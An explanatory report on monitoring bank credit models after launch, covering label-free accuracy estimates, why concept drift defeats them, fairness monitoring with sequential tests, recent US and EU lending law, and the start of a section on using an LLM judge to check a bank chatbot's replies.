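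Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced average confidence with a confidence threshold. Suppose the model predicted 92% of the reference loans correctly. The analyst finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeded on 92% of those loans, say 0.70. If its confidence exceeds 0.70 on only 88% of this month's loans, its estimated accuracy is 88%.

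The tests used collections of images and text. On a newly collected version of a large set of photographs, the threshold estimate had a mean error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging. The errors were much larger when the new photographs showed subtypes of objects that were missing from the training data. In one such test, they were 18.3 points for the threshold estimate and 29.9 for averaging. The equivalent for a lender is a new type of customer, and an accuracy estimate that is off by 18 points would be useless.

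### Reweighting the old loans

A change in the mix of applicants can worsen a model's calibration. Suppose that, among reference borrowers with a predicted risk of 5%, a quarter were under 30 and defaulted at a rate of 8%, while the rest defaulted at 4%, so the average was 5%, as predicted. If the phone adverts then raise the share of under-30s in this group to three quarters, the average rises to 7%, even though the default rate within each age group hasn't changed.

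Reweighting corrects for this by making old loans count for more if they resemble the new ones. The weights come from a domain classifier, the kind of model described earlier that learns to tell reference records from live ones. If it gives a reference record a probability h of being live, the weight is

w = (number of reference records / number of live records) × h / (1 − h)

In the example, with equal numbers of old and new records, h is 0.75 for the younger borrowers and 0.25 for the older ones. Each younger borrower in the reference data therefore gets a weight of 3, and each older one gets a weight of 1/3. The weighted default rate is 7%, which is correct.

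An analyst can use these weights to recalculate the model's accuracy directly from the old loans. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) instead used the weights to recalibrate the model's probabilities, then averaged the recalibrated probabilities as before. They compared the methods on US census data, using five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has a job, in each of the 50 states. They trained five types of model on data from 2015 and used 2016 as reference data. They then used each method to estimate the models' performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, the comparison covered 959 combinations of dataset and model, and 36,557 batches.

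The table gives the average error of each estimate, divided by how much a batch's result typically varies by chance. The F1 score combines precision with the share of positive cases that the model finds.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
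| Reweighted old results | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Reweighted calibration, then averaging | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For a model that is 90% accurate, an error of 1 in this table is about 0.7 percentage points. No method could get close to zero, because each batch's true result varies by chance. Even if the model were perfectly stable, assuming no change would give an error of about 0.8 for accuracy. The best method came close to that, but plain averaging achieved most of the improvement, and a bank might reasonably start there. The threshold method was barely better than assuming no change, and for AUC it was worse, so success on photographs seems to be a poor guide to success on tables of personal data.

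Three of the four authors work at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software. Their method also performed best in a second set of tests, on eight datasets covering subjects such as diabetes and hospital readmissions, where the relation between inputs and outcomes may also have shifted. It reduced the accuracy error in those tests from 2.11 to 1.52, which is still higher than its error in the census tests. Neither set of tests involved loans, and the US economy grew throughout 2015 to 2018, so the census results show little about how well the methods would work in a recession.

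Reweighting is also unreliable for groups that used to be rare. If ten of 10,000 reference loans went to a type of customer who now makes up 30% of borrowers, each of those ten loans is given a weight of 300, so one default among them raises the estimated default rate by three percentage points. If the reference data contain no customers of that type, reweighting can't account for them at all. Białek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the method needs more reference data as the number of inputs grows.

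### Training a metamodel on damaged data

The method from *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*, described earlier, relies on deliberately damaged copies of old data. BBVA's *PerformancePredictor* summarises the base model's outputs on each copy as 21 percentiles, running from the lowest output to the highest in steps of five, and each copy supplies one training example. With invented figures, and only two of the percentiles, the examples for the credit model might look like this:

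| Damage to 10,000 old loans | Median predicted risk | 95th percentile | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 14% | 94% |
| Income multiplied by 12 in 20% of records | 2.2% | 12% | 92% |
| Employment history deleted in 20% of records | 4.1% | 22% | 88% |
| Employment history deleted in 40% of records | 5.3% | 27% | 82% |

If this month's median is 4.7% and the 95th percentile is 25%, the metamodel would put the accuracy at around 85%.

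Users of BBVA's software can specify the kinds of damage to try. Otherwise, the software can compare the old data with the live data and create damage that resembles the drift it finds. This partly solves the problem of unanticipated shifts, as long as they show up in the inputs.

The damage affects only the inputs, and every loan keeps its original outcome. Changing some repaid loans into defaults would not teach the metamodel about recessions, because the base model's inputs and outputs would stay the same. The metamodel would have two training examples with identical percentiles and different accuracies, and nothing to indicate which one applied to the current month.

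*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a related design in which a second model estimates the base model's error on each live record. An alarm goes off when the share of records with high estimated errors has risen too far. The alarm uses statistical bounds that stay valid under continuous checking, so a bank could check the results every day without accumulating false alarms. The paper acknowledges that the estimates may become unreliable once the data have shifted, and that this is difficult to detect without outcomes.

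### What a recession does to the estimates

Take the 3,000 approved borrowers again, and suppose a recession doubles everyone's risk while their application forms look the same as ever.

| Group of 1,000 | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | True rate in the recession | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2% | 20 | 4% | 40 |
| Medium risk | 5% | 50 | 10% | 100 |
| High risk | 20% | 200 | 40% | 400 |
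| Total | | 270 | | 540 |

The sum of the model's probabilities is still 270, and the PSI is zero. Reweighting doesn't help, because the domain classifier finds no difference between old and new applicants, so every weight is 1. The metamodel trained on damaged data receives the same percentiles as it would for undamaged data, so it reports normal accuracy. The bank believes the model is 91% accurate when the true figure is 82%. If each default costs €5,000, the bank loses €2.7 million instead of the expected €1.35 million.

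The confidence interval of 240 to 300 defaults gives no protection, since it allows only for chance. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated accuracy cannot be larger than the average error in the probabilities. Here the probabilities are too low by 2, 5 and 20 percentage points, an average of 9, which equals the gap between 91% and 82%. But the bank cannot use this guarantee, because it would need outcomes to measure the error in the probabilities.

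The model still ranks borrowers as well as it did. The riskiest group accounts for 400 of the 540 defaults, or 74%, the same share as before. Das and Ghoshal mention this kind of failure, in which a model still separates good borrowers from bad ones but underestimates how risky they all are. If the bank knew about the problem, it could keep the model and simply double its probabilities.

A doubling is large but plausible. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* uses about a decade of loans from the US platform Lending Club, and their default rate ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the year. Some of that variation probably came from changes in who was borrowing.

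The assumption that the forms would not change is less realistic. In a real recession, some applicants would report lower incomes or recent missed payments, and the estimate would rise above 270. But it would rise only as far as the old relation between those inputs and default implies, and an applicant whose employer is about to close may still look safe on paper.

### Why a better formula would not help

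On the day the bank makes these 3,000 loans, it cannot tell whether 270 or 540 borrowers will default. The data it holds are the same in both cases, so any formula applied to them gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one.

Let p_s(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the reference period, and p_t(x) the distribution of live inputs. Garg and colleagues state that even if a bank knows both perfectly, it can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if the two distributions determine a single p_t(y | x), the current relation between inputs and outcomes. They do so only when combined with an assumption about the kind of shift. A bank that knew the current relation could use it to score applicants instead of the old model, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model.

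Two assumptions about how applicants have changed are common. Under covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but applicants of a given type carry the same risk as before. Under label shift, the share of defaulters changes, but defaulters and people who repay each look the same as before. Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can give correct results under both.

The difference can be very large. Suppose 10% of past borrowers defaulted. Of the defaulters, 60% had a missed payment on record, compared with 20% of everyone else, which makes 24% of all borrowers. This month the share with a missed payment is 32%.

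- Under covariate shift, borrowers with a missed payment still default at 25% and the others at 5.3%. The new default rate is 0.32 × 25% + 0.68 × 5.3% = 11.6%.
- Under label shift, the new default rate has to be 30%, because 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 20% = 32%.

Both answers fit the data exactly. To choose between them, someone has to know why missed payments have become more common. If the bank has started advertising to people with patchy credit records, 11.6% is the better guess. If a large local employer has just closed, the answer may be 30%.

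*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) instead assumes that the share of defaulters and a few of the inputs shift together, and proves that the answer is still unique. The bank then has to trust that only a few inputs have shifted. None of this helps with unrestricted concept drift, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* notes that nobody can identify such drift without outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, estimates based on a model's own probabilities typically make the model look better than it is.

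### UK banks' models in the pandemic

The Covid pandemic exposed many models to this kind of change at once, bringing both data drift and concept drift. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports a Bank of England survey from August 2020 in which around 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew think the likely cause was the sharp movement in unemployment and in mortgage forbearance, where lenders let borrowers pause or reduce their payments. Banks also had to recalibrate traditional models.

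The survey covered only 26 banks, though together they held around 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The 35% is therefore about nine banks. The results give the fall in performance only as "small" or "large", and don't show whether the affected models scored loans, detected fraud or answered customers.

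The survey took place in August 2020, when no loan made during the pandemic had reached its twelve-month outcome. The banks that reported harm may have seen it in older loans or in quicker outcomes such as fraud. Some of the banks that reported no harm may not have known about it yet.

The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation instead of static testing. This helps with data drift, but less with concept drift, because a bank that repeated the calculation in the recession example every day would get 270 each time.

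### Getting information about outcomes sooner

To avoid this problem, a bank needs evidence of how borrowers are behaving now, and early arrears are the most direct source. Suppose that in the past, 90 out of 3,000 borrowers missed a payment within three months and 270 defaulted within a year, a ratio of three defaults to each early missed payment. If 180 of 3,000 new borrowers miss a payment within three months, the bank would expect 540 defaults at the same ratio. Chance alone would rarely push the early count above 110, so the bank has a clear warning nine months before the final outcomes are known.

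Using the ratio assumes that it will stay the same as in the past. Forbearance can make that assumption wrong, because a borrower with permission to pause payments is not in arrears, whatever their finances are like. A bank using early arrears in 2020 would have had to count payment pauses separately.

A challenger model scores the same applicants as the main model, and disagreement between the two can reveal a problem. The challenger needs to draw on different information. If the bank trained both models on loans from before the recession, both will predict about 270 defaults, and their agreement won't be evidence that the prediction is right. Garg and colleagues tested an estimate based on the disagreement between two models that differed only in the randomness of their training. On a collection of Amazon reviews, this estimate was off by 17.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for averaging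 one model's confidence.

A challenger that uses current-account transactions would be more helpful, because it might detect falling wages before they appear on application forms. For a similar reason, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an outside foundation model (a large general-purpose model) as a reference in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. They argue that a model's biases get worse when the data shift, which makes its outputs a poor guide to its performance. Experienced loan officers can also act as challengers. Das and Ghoshal recommend recording how often the officers overrule the model, because repeatedly overruling it on similar cases is evidence that something has changed.

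Early arrears and most challengers can't show whether declined applicants would have repaid. To find out, the bank has to lend to some of them. If it approves a random 1% of the 4,000 people it would otherwise decline each month, it makes 480 such loans a year. Suppose 20% of them default at a cost of €5,000 each. The bank loses €480,000 before interest, and learns that the default rate among declined applicants is between about 16% and 24%. In the earlier example, this narrows the range for the model's accuracy across all applicants from 57.6–97.6% to about 64–67%. The accuracy is low because a cautious lender declines many people who would have repaid.

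Random approvals still take a year to produce an outcome, and the bank would have to keep the loans small because it considers these borrowers likely to struggle. It might learn more from each loan by choosing cases where its estimate of the model's accuracy is least certain. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a similar system, which tracks gradual shifts step by step without known outcomes, then obtains a few when its estimate becomes too uncertain. This would suit fraud teams better than lenders, because an investigator can often establish within days whether a suspicious payment was fraudulent.

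Macroeconomic indicators are available much sooner than loan outcomes. Suppose a bank's default rate has historically risen by 15% for every additional percentage point of unemployment. If unemployment goes from 4% to 8%, the bank would multiply its 270 expected defaults by 1.15⁴, or about 1.75, and expect 472. But most banks have good data on only two or three recessions, and the next one may be different. The Bank of England said that neither economic data nor historical predictors alone could have forecast the pandemic downturn.

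A single corrected figure such as 472 would therefore be too precise. It would be more honest to report three estimates: 270 defaults if risks have not changed, 405 if they have risen by half, and 540 if they have doubled. The bank can then decide how much it would tighten lending in each case, and use the first few months of arrears to find out which case applies.

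## How can a monitor detect bias that appears after launch?

A credit model can get worse for one group of applicants while its overall accuracy hardly changes. If the group makes up a tenth of applicants and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 80%, the overall figure drops by only one percentage point. To catch this, a bank has to keep comparing the model's accuracy across groups after launch.

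### How a fair model becomes unfair

The simplest cause is a change in who applies. Suppose the credit model approves 60% of applicants with long credit histories and 30% of those with short ones, regardless of group. Everyone in group A has a long history, but a fifth of group B's applicants have short ones, so group B's approval rate is 54%, or 0.90 times group A's. Then the phone adverts attract younger people, and the share of group B's applicants with short histories rises to half. The group's approval rate falls to 45% and the ratio to 0.75, although the model hasn't changed.

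A retrained model can be as accurate as the old one and still treat one group worse, often through a proxy, an input that carries information about group membership. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, credit Barocas and Selbst (2016) with the basic account of how a model that never receives anyone's race can still disadvantage a racial group when other inputs are related to both race and default.

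An input can become a proxy for group membership after launch. Suppose the bank records which shopping app referred each applicant. At first this doesn't help predict an applicant's group, but then one app becomes popular mainly in group B's neighbourhoods. If that app's users default more often, the next version of the model will learn to give lower scores to all of them, including those who would have repaid. An analyst can look for new proxies by training a small classifier every quarter to predict group membership from the model's inputs, and checking which inputs have become more predictive.

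Aldridge and Krawciw extend the argument to fraud. If developers penalise a fraud model for missing fraud but not for blocking genuine payments, the model may learn to block far more payments from some groups than from others.

The model's decisions can also change the applicants it assesses later. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that lends at equal rates to eligible people in a richer and a poorer group. If many borrowers in the poorer group default, their credit scores fall and the group looks riskier in the next round. In the paper's simulation, a borrower's score rose by one point after a repayment, fell by one after a default, and stayed the same after a refusal. A policy that only maximised the bank's reward became fairer in the long run than one that also equalised approval rates for eligible applicants across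 the two groups. Real credit scores are more complicated, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a fairness rule set at launch will keep outcomes fair.

The team's monitor correctly tracked the gap between the groups' average scores throughout, taking about three microseconds per update. It had advantages that a bank lacks, since it had data on everyone's group and immediate data on whether each loan was repaid.

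### Three measures that can conflict

A monitor can track three kinds of measure:

- **The approval-rate ratio** is one group's approval rate divided by the other's. It should be close to 1.
- **Gaps in error rates** compare the model's mistakes. The equal opportunity gap, for example, is the difference between the groups in the share of good borrowers (those who would repay) whom the bank approves.
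- **Calibration by group** compares predicted with actual default rates inside each group.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the model rates each one as either low risk, meaning a 5% chance of default, or high risk, meaning a 30% chance. These figures are correct for both groups. The bank approves the low-risk applicants and declines the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants, all approved | 800 | 500 |
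| High-risk applicants, all declined | 200 | 500 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 825 |
| Share of these whom the bank approves | 84% | 58% |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 5% | 5% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and a low-risk applicant gets a loan whichever group they belong to. Yet the approval-rate ratio is 0.63, and an applicant who would repay is much less likely to get a loan in group B than in group A. The bank could equalise approval rates by accepting 300 of group B's high-risk applicants, but 14% of group B's borrowers would then default, and the bank would be using a different cut-off for each group. With a single cut-off, a calibrated model generally produces unequal approval and error rates when the groups default at different rates.

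A bank therefore has to decide before launch which measure matters most and what value it will accept. Otherwise someone can find a measure that makes the model look either fair or unfair.

The measures also differ in how soon they are available. The bank knows its approval rates the same day, so they give the earliest warning, but they reveal the least about whether a difference is justified. To calculate calibration and error rates, the bank needs the loans' outcomes, which it never learns for declined applicants.

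A common cut-off for the ratio is 0.8, below which the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from US employment law, counts a result as a warning sign. Like the usual PSI thresholds, this cut-off doesn't depend on sample size. If the true approval rate is 60% in both groups and each has 50 applicants a month, group B's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance in roughly one month out of ten.

### Checking every day without inflating false alarms

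An ordinary significance test accounts for sample size but not for repeated use. Suppose the bank tests each month's decisions for a gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If there is no gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% over a year and 84% over three years. The bank could make each test stricter than the last, for example by halving the allowed chance of a false alarm each month, but by the twelfth month that chance would be 0.001% and the test would miss almost every real gap.

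Sequential tests solve this problem. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a sceptic who bets that the model is unfair:

1. The sceptic starts with €1.
2. Before seeing the next decision from each group, the sceptic stakes part of the money, say 20%, on group A's applicant doing better.
3. If the bank approves A's applicant and declines B's, the money grows by 20%. In the opposite case it shrinks by 20%. If both applicants get the same answer, it stays the same.
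4. If the money ever reaches €20, the sceptic raises an alarm.

With K for the money, λ for the stake, and Y equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, each round is

K(new) = K(old) × [1 + λ × (Y_A − Y_B)]

If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so on average each bet leaves the sceptic's money unchanged. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money *ever* reaches €20 is then at most 1 in 20. The bank can therefore check after every application, for as long as it likes, and the overall chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

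Suppose the true approval rates are 60% and 45%. The sceptic wins 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and loses 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. The money typically grows by about 2% per pair and reaches €20 after about 150 pairs, roughly a day's applications if the groups are equal in size.

Small gaps take much longer to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. For approval rates of 60% and 57%, the test would need about 3,200 pairs even with the best stake, which would take nearly three weeks to collect. If group B made up a tenth of applicants, there would be 1,000 pairs a month, and the test would take more than three months.

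The published method adjusts the stake as results come in, rather than fixing it at 20%, and can bet on either group. It can also ignore gaps smaller than a chosen tolerance, which a large lender needs here as much as in tests for drift.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with an ordinary test repeated on successive batches. They used data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance, and models that violated equal opportunity. The gap between groups was about three percentage points in the credit data and six in the insurance data. The ordinary test raised far too many false alarms without a correction and was slow with the halving correction. Betting stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest method at any given rate.

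A further test on the census data ran a fair model for 400 steps and then swapped in an unfair one, as a bad retraining might. All the methods took longer to detect the bias, but the betting method still did better than the corrected test, which now sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit. The betting method is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and later closes. Label delay is a more practical problem for lenders, because measuring equal opportunity requires knowing who repaid.

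Some monitors report a range for the size of the gap instead of an alarm. In Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, the 95% margin of error for a difference in approval rates after t pairs is

√((2 / t) × ln 40)

After a month with 5,000 pairs, the formula gives a range of about 3.8 percentage points either way. This range holds for a single check at a time fixed in advance. The paper also gives a wider range that holds at all times at once, which is the right one for a monitor that staff check every day.

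In simulated lending where the monitor could see everything relevant, its ranges were centred on the true values, and each update took between 13 and 22 microseconds. In a second simulation, which hid the applicants' credit scores and other details, the range still included every possible value after about 700 million observations. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points would take about a trillion observations, or millions of years at 10,000 applications a month. The range was so wide mainly because of a very cautious assumption about how long past events affect later ones, so a better bound might help a lot.

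Few banks would want to program such tests from scratch. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues write in *FairMon* (2026) that the available monitoring tools have critical shortcomings for this job because they were built for other uses. The team's own tool lets an analyst directly specify a quantity such as "the approval rate, given membership of group B".

### When the bank has to guess who belongs to which group

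All of these methods require the bank to know each applicant's group. US mortgage lenders have to record race, but for most other consumer loans, lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about it. Analysts therefore often infer it from surnames and addresses.

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B. The applicant's district is home to 0.2% of everyone in group B and 0.05% of everyone in group A. If surname and address are unrelated within each group, the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is

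(0.70 × 0.2) / (0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 90%.

One applicant in ten with these details will belong to the other group, and such errors can hide a disparity. Take two groups of equal size with true approval rates of 60% and 45%, and suppose the method puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, regardless of whether the bank approved them. The people labelled A are then 80% true A and 20% true B:

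0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 45% = 57%

For those labelled B, the same sum gives 0.80 × 45% + 0.20 × 60% = 48%. The observed ratio is 48 / 57 = 0.84, which passes the four-fifths test even though the true ratio of 0.75 fails it.

In this case, if a share e of each group is assigned to the wrong group, the observed gap is the true gap times (1 − 2e). With an error rate of 20%, the bank can divide its observed 9 points by 0.6 to recover the true 15. If it knows only that the error rate is between 10% and 25%, it can conclude that the true gap is between about 11 and 18 points. The betting test also needs almost three times as many pairs to detect a 9-point gap as a 15-point one.

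The correction fails if the labelling errors are related to the loan decision, which is likely when analysts infer group from addresses. The method tends to mistake people in group B for group A when they live in richer, mostly group A areas, and these people may also be more likely to get a loan. Suppose the bank approves 60% of these mislabelled people and 41.25% of the rest of group B, so that the group's average is still 45%. Likewise, suppose it approves 45% of the mislabelled people in group A and 63.75% of the others.

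| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval rates | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Observed, errors unrelated to the decision | 57% | 48% | 0.84 |
| Observed, errors related to the decision | 63% | 42% | 0.67 |

The error rate is 20% in both of the lower rows, but one row understates the disparity and the other overstates it. A bank that also makes mortgage loans could run the inference on its mortgage customers, whose race it has on record, and measure how the errors relate to approvals. Those customers are probably richer and older than the people who apply for personal loans, so this is only a partial check. The errors can also change over time. If group B's families start moving into new districts, the observed ratio will change even if the bank treats everyone as before.

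### What studies of lending have found

Aldridge and Krawciw summarise two studies of US mortgages whose findings seem to conflict. Fuster and colleagues (2022) found that replacing a traditional underwriting model with a machine-learning model increased the disparity in credit outcomes both between and within racial and ethnic groups. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that lenders using algorithms charged Latinx and Black borrowers higher rates than other comparable borrowers, but the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders.

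Fuster and colleagues compared a flexible statistical model with a simpler one, while Bartlett and colleagues compared algorithmic lenders with traditional ones. An algorithm could be fairer than a loan officer but less fair than the algorithm it replaced. The comparison between models matters more for a monitor, because banks that already use models keep replacing them with more flexible ones. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the extra disparity to the new model's flexibility in finding statistical relationships, rather than to inputs that act as proxies for race. If that is right, a bank that removes the obvious proxies may still find a disparity, so it will need to measure outcomes.

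Broader figures show large racial differences in lending and homeownership but not what caused them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), reports that as of 2023 mortgage lenders denied applicants of colour more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income, loan size and other factors. It also puts the gap between Black and white homeownership rates at 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. The NCLC represents plaintiffs in a lawsuit on the subject. The homeownership gap also reflects wealth, family history and housing policy as well as lending. None of this evidence follows a single model from launch onwards, so it can't show how often a fair model becomes unfair.

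### US law since 2025

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deliberate discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others without a legitimate business justification. Bias that appears in a model after launch nearly always falls under disparate impact, because nobody intended it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in all kinds of credit. Its implementing regulation, Regulation B, referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact from 1977 until this year, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency then removed disparate impact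 from their examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026).

The CFPB went further in April 2026 with a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Act does not provide for an effects test. A neutral criterion that works as a proxy is still illegal, but only if the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm a protected group, according to the text in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The CFPB has also closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in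 August.

Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows such claims. The Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and other credit secured on a home. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact rules, but an agency cannot overturn a Supreme Court ruling. State laws are also unchanged, and 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to disparate-impact protections, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). The rule therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

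Even there, the position may not last, because two organisations sued in Massachusetts in October to overturn the rule. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that in November the CFPB asked a judge in Washington to uphold the rule against a separate challenge. The rule was still in force in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

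The CFPB expects lenders to spend less on monitoring as a result, but acknowledges that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit, according to GAO's summary for Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Mondaq's commentary *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B* concludes that creditors no longer need to guard against unintentional discrimination from "morphing credit models". That is a fair reading of the new rule, but poor advice for a bank that makes mortgages or lends in a state with its own law.

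### EU rules on sensitive data

European law has moved towards allowing more testing. The EU's AI Act treats models that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, though not fraud detectors, and requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. This is difficult when data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion or health, so the original Act included an exception in Article 10(5). Van Bekkum (2024) describes the exception as a permission for providers, meaning the organisations that develop a system. On that reading, it did not cover a bank that bought its credit model from a vendor, because the bank was a deployer.

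An amendment that EU lawmakers adopted in June 2026 replaced this with a broader permission. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, both providers and deployers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. They have to meet several conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be good enough for the purpose.
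- The bank must pseudonymise the data, limit its reuse and control who has access.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit a one-off audit better than permanent monitoring. A monitor needs new group data every month, and the bank would have to justify each round as strictly necessary. It could probably delete the individual records and keep each group's monthly approval rates. The ban on access by other parties also seems to rule out sending the data to an outside monitoring company. Age and sex are not special categories, so a bank can test for gaps by age or sex without relying on this exception.

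The article does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. The duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Caroli (2026) in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. Caroli adds that civil-society groups opposed the wider permission because it would expand the collection of sensitive data, while legislators considered reducing bias a comparable public interest.

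### Should banks monitor outcomes by group?

The main argument against doing so is that unequal outcomes do not prove unfair treatment. In the example with two risk levels, the model assessed everyone's risk correctly, but the approval-rate ratio was still 0.63. Critics fear that lenders under pressure to improve this ratio will start making decisions by race. The CFPB argued that liability for disparate impact may push creditors to balance racial outcomes in a way that conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The American Bankers Association said that the housing department's rule "creates incentives to discriminate rather than reducing discrimination". However, the association asked the department to replace the rule with one closer to the Supreme Court's ruling, not to end disparate-impact claims.

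Monitoring also creates a legal risk. If a report shows that an input has become a proxy for race and the bank keeps using that input, a plaintiff could present the report as evidence that the bank intended to discriminate. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against checking for proxies, but this would protect the bank only until someone else calculated the same figures. Outsiders can do this fairly easily for mortgages because US lenders report much of the data.

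Supporters of monitoring reply that discrimination persists, sometimes in forms that appear only in aggregate data. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would earn another $2 billion a year if Black customers had access to financial products at the same rates as white customers. Even if that estimate is wrong, a lender loses business when it rejects people who would have repaid. In the example, the bank turned away 350 such people in group B, compared with only 140 in group A.

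Most of the objections concern what a bank does about a gap, and measuring a gap does not commit the bank to equal approval rates. Suppose the monitor finds that the ratio has fallen from 0.90 to 0.75, and an analyst traces the fall to applicants with short credit histories. If those applicants default as often as the model predicts, the bank may decide to change nothing. If they repay more often than predicted, the model overestimates their risk, and the bank can add a better input, such as rent payment records, for applicants in every group. The score does not use race, and the bank gains customers it had been rejecting by mistake.

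## How can one AI system check a chatbot or an agent?

A bank can compare a credit model's scores with which loans have gone bad a year later, but often nothing that happens later shows whether a chatbot's answers were right. For example, a customer who gets a wrong answer about a fee may simply pay it. The bank could calculate a PSI for the topics of customers' questions or the length of the replies, but neither would reveal a wrong answer.

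Two messages can mean the same thing but share few words, so comparing each reply with a reference answer doesn't solve the problem. In *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations*, Iglesias, Batra and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to imitate bank customers and compared its messages with those of the real customers in 600 transcripts. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the best version scored 0.85 for meaning but only 0.19 for wording.

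A bank that rents its LLM from a vendor also has less control over when the model changes. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, warn that a newer model can score better on a benchmark but differ in which requests it refuses or how reliably it uses tools. They recommend retesting after every switch, using previously accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the bank won't know to retest, so it needs to run a fixed set of questions regularly. If 190 out of 200 answers usually pass and one night only 175 do, something has probably changed.

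### Following one answer through the check

Suppose a bank charges €15 for each day that an account ends more than €50 overdrawn, and its policy lets each customer reclaim one such fee a year. A customer asks why the bank took €45 and whether they can have it back. The chatbot drafts a reply saying that the account was more than €50 overdrawn on three days in March, and that the bank will refund the full €45 because this is the customer's first request this year. The reply explains the charge correctly, but the refund should be €15.

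Before the reply goes out, the bank's software sends it to an LLM judge with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot at the UK bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Its judge gives yes-or-no ratings on criteria such as factual accuracy, compliance, relevance and empathy. For the overdraft reply, the criteria might be that every figure matches the account record, every statement about refunds follows from the policy, the reply answers the question, and the tone is polite.

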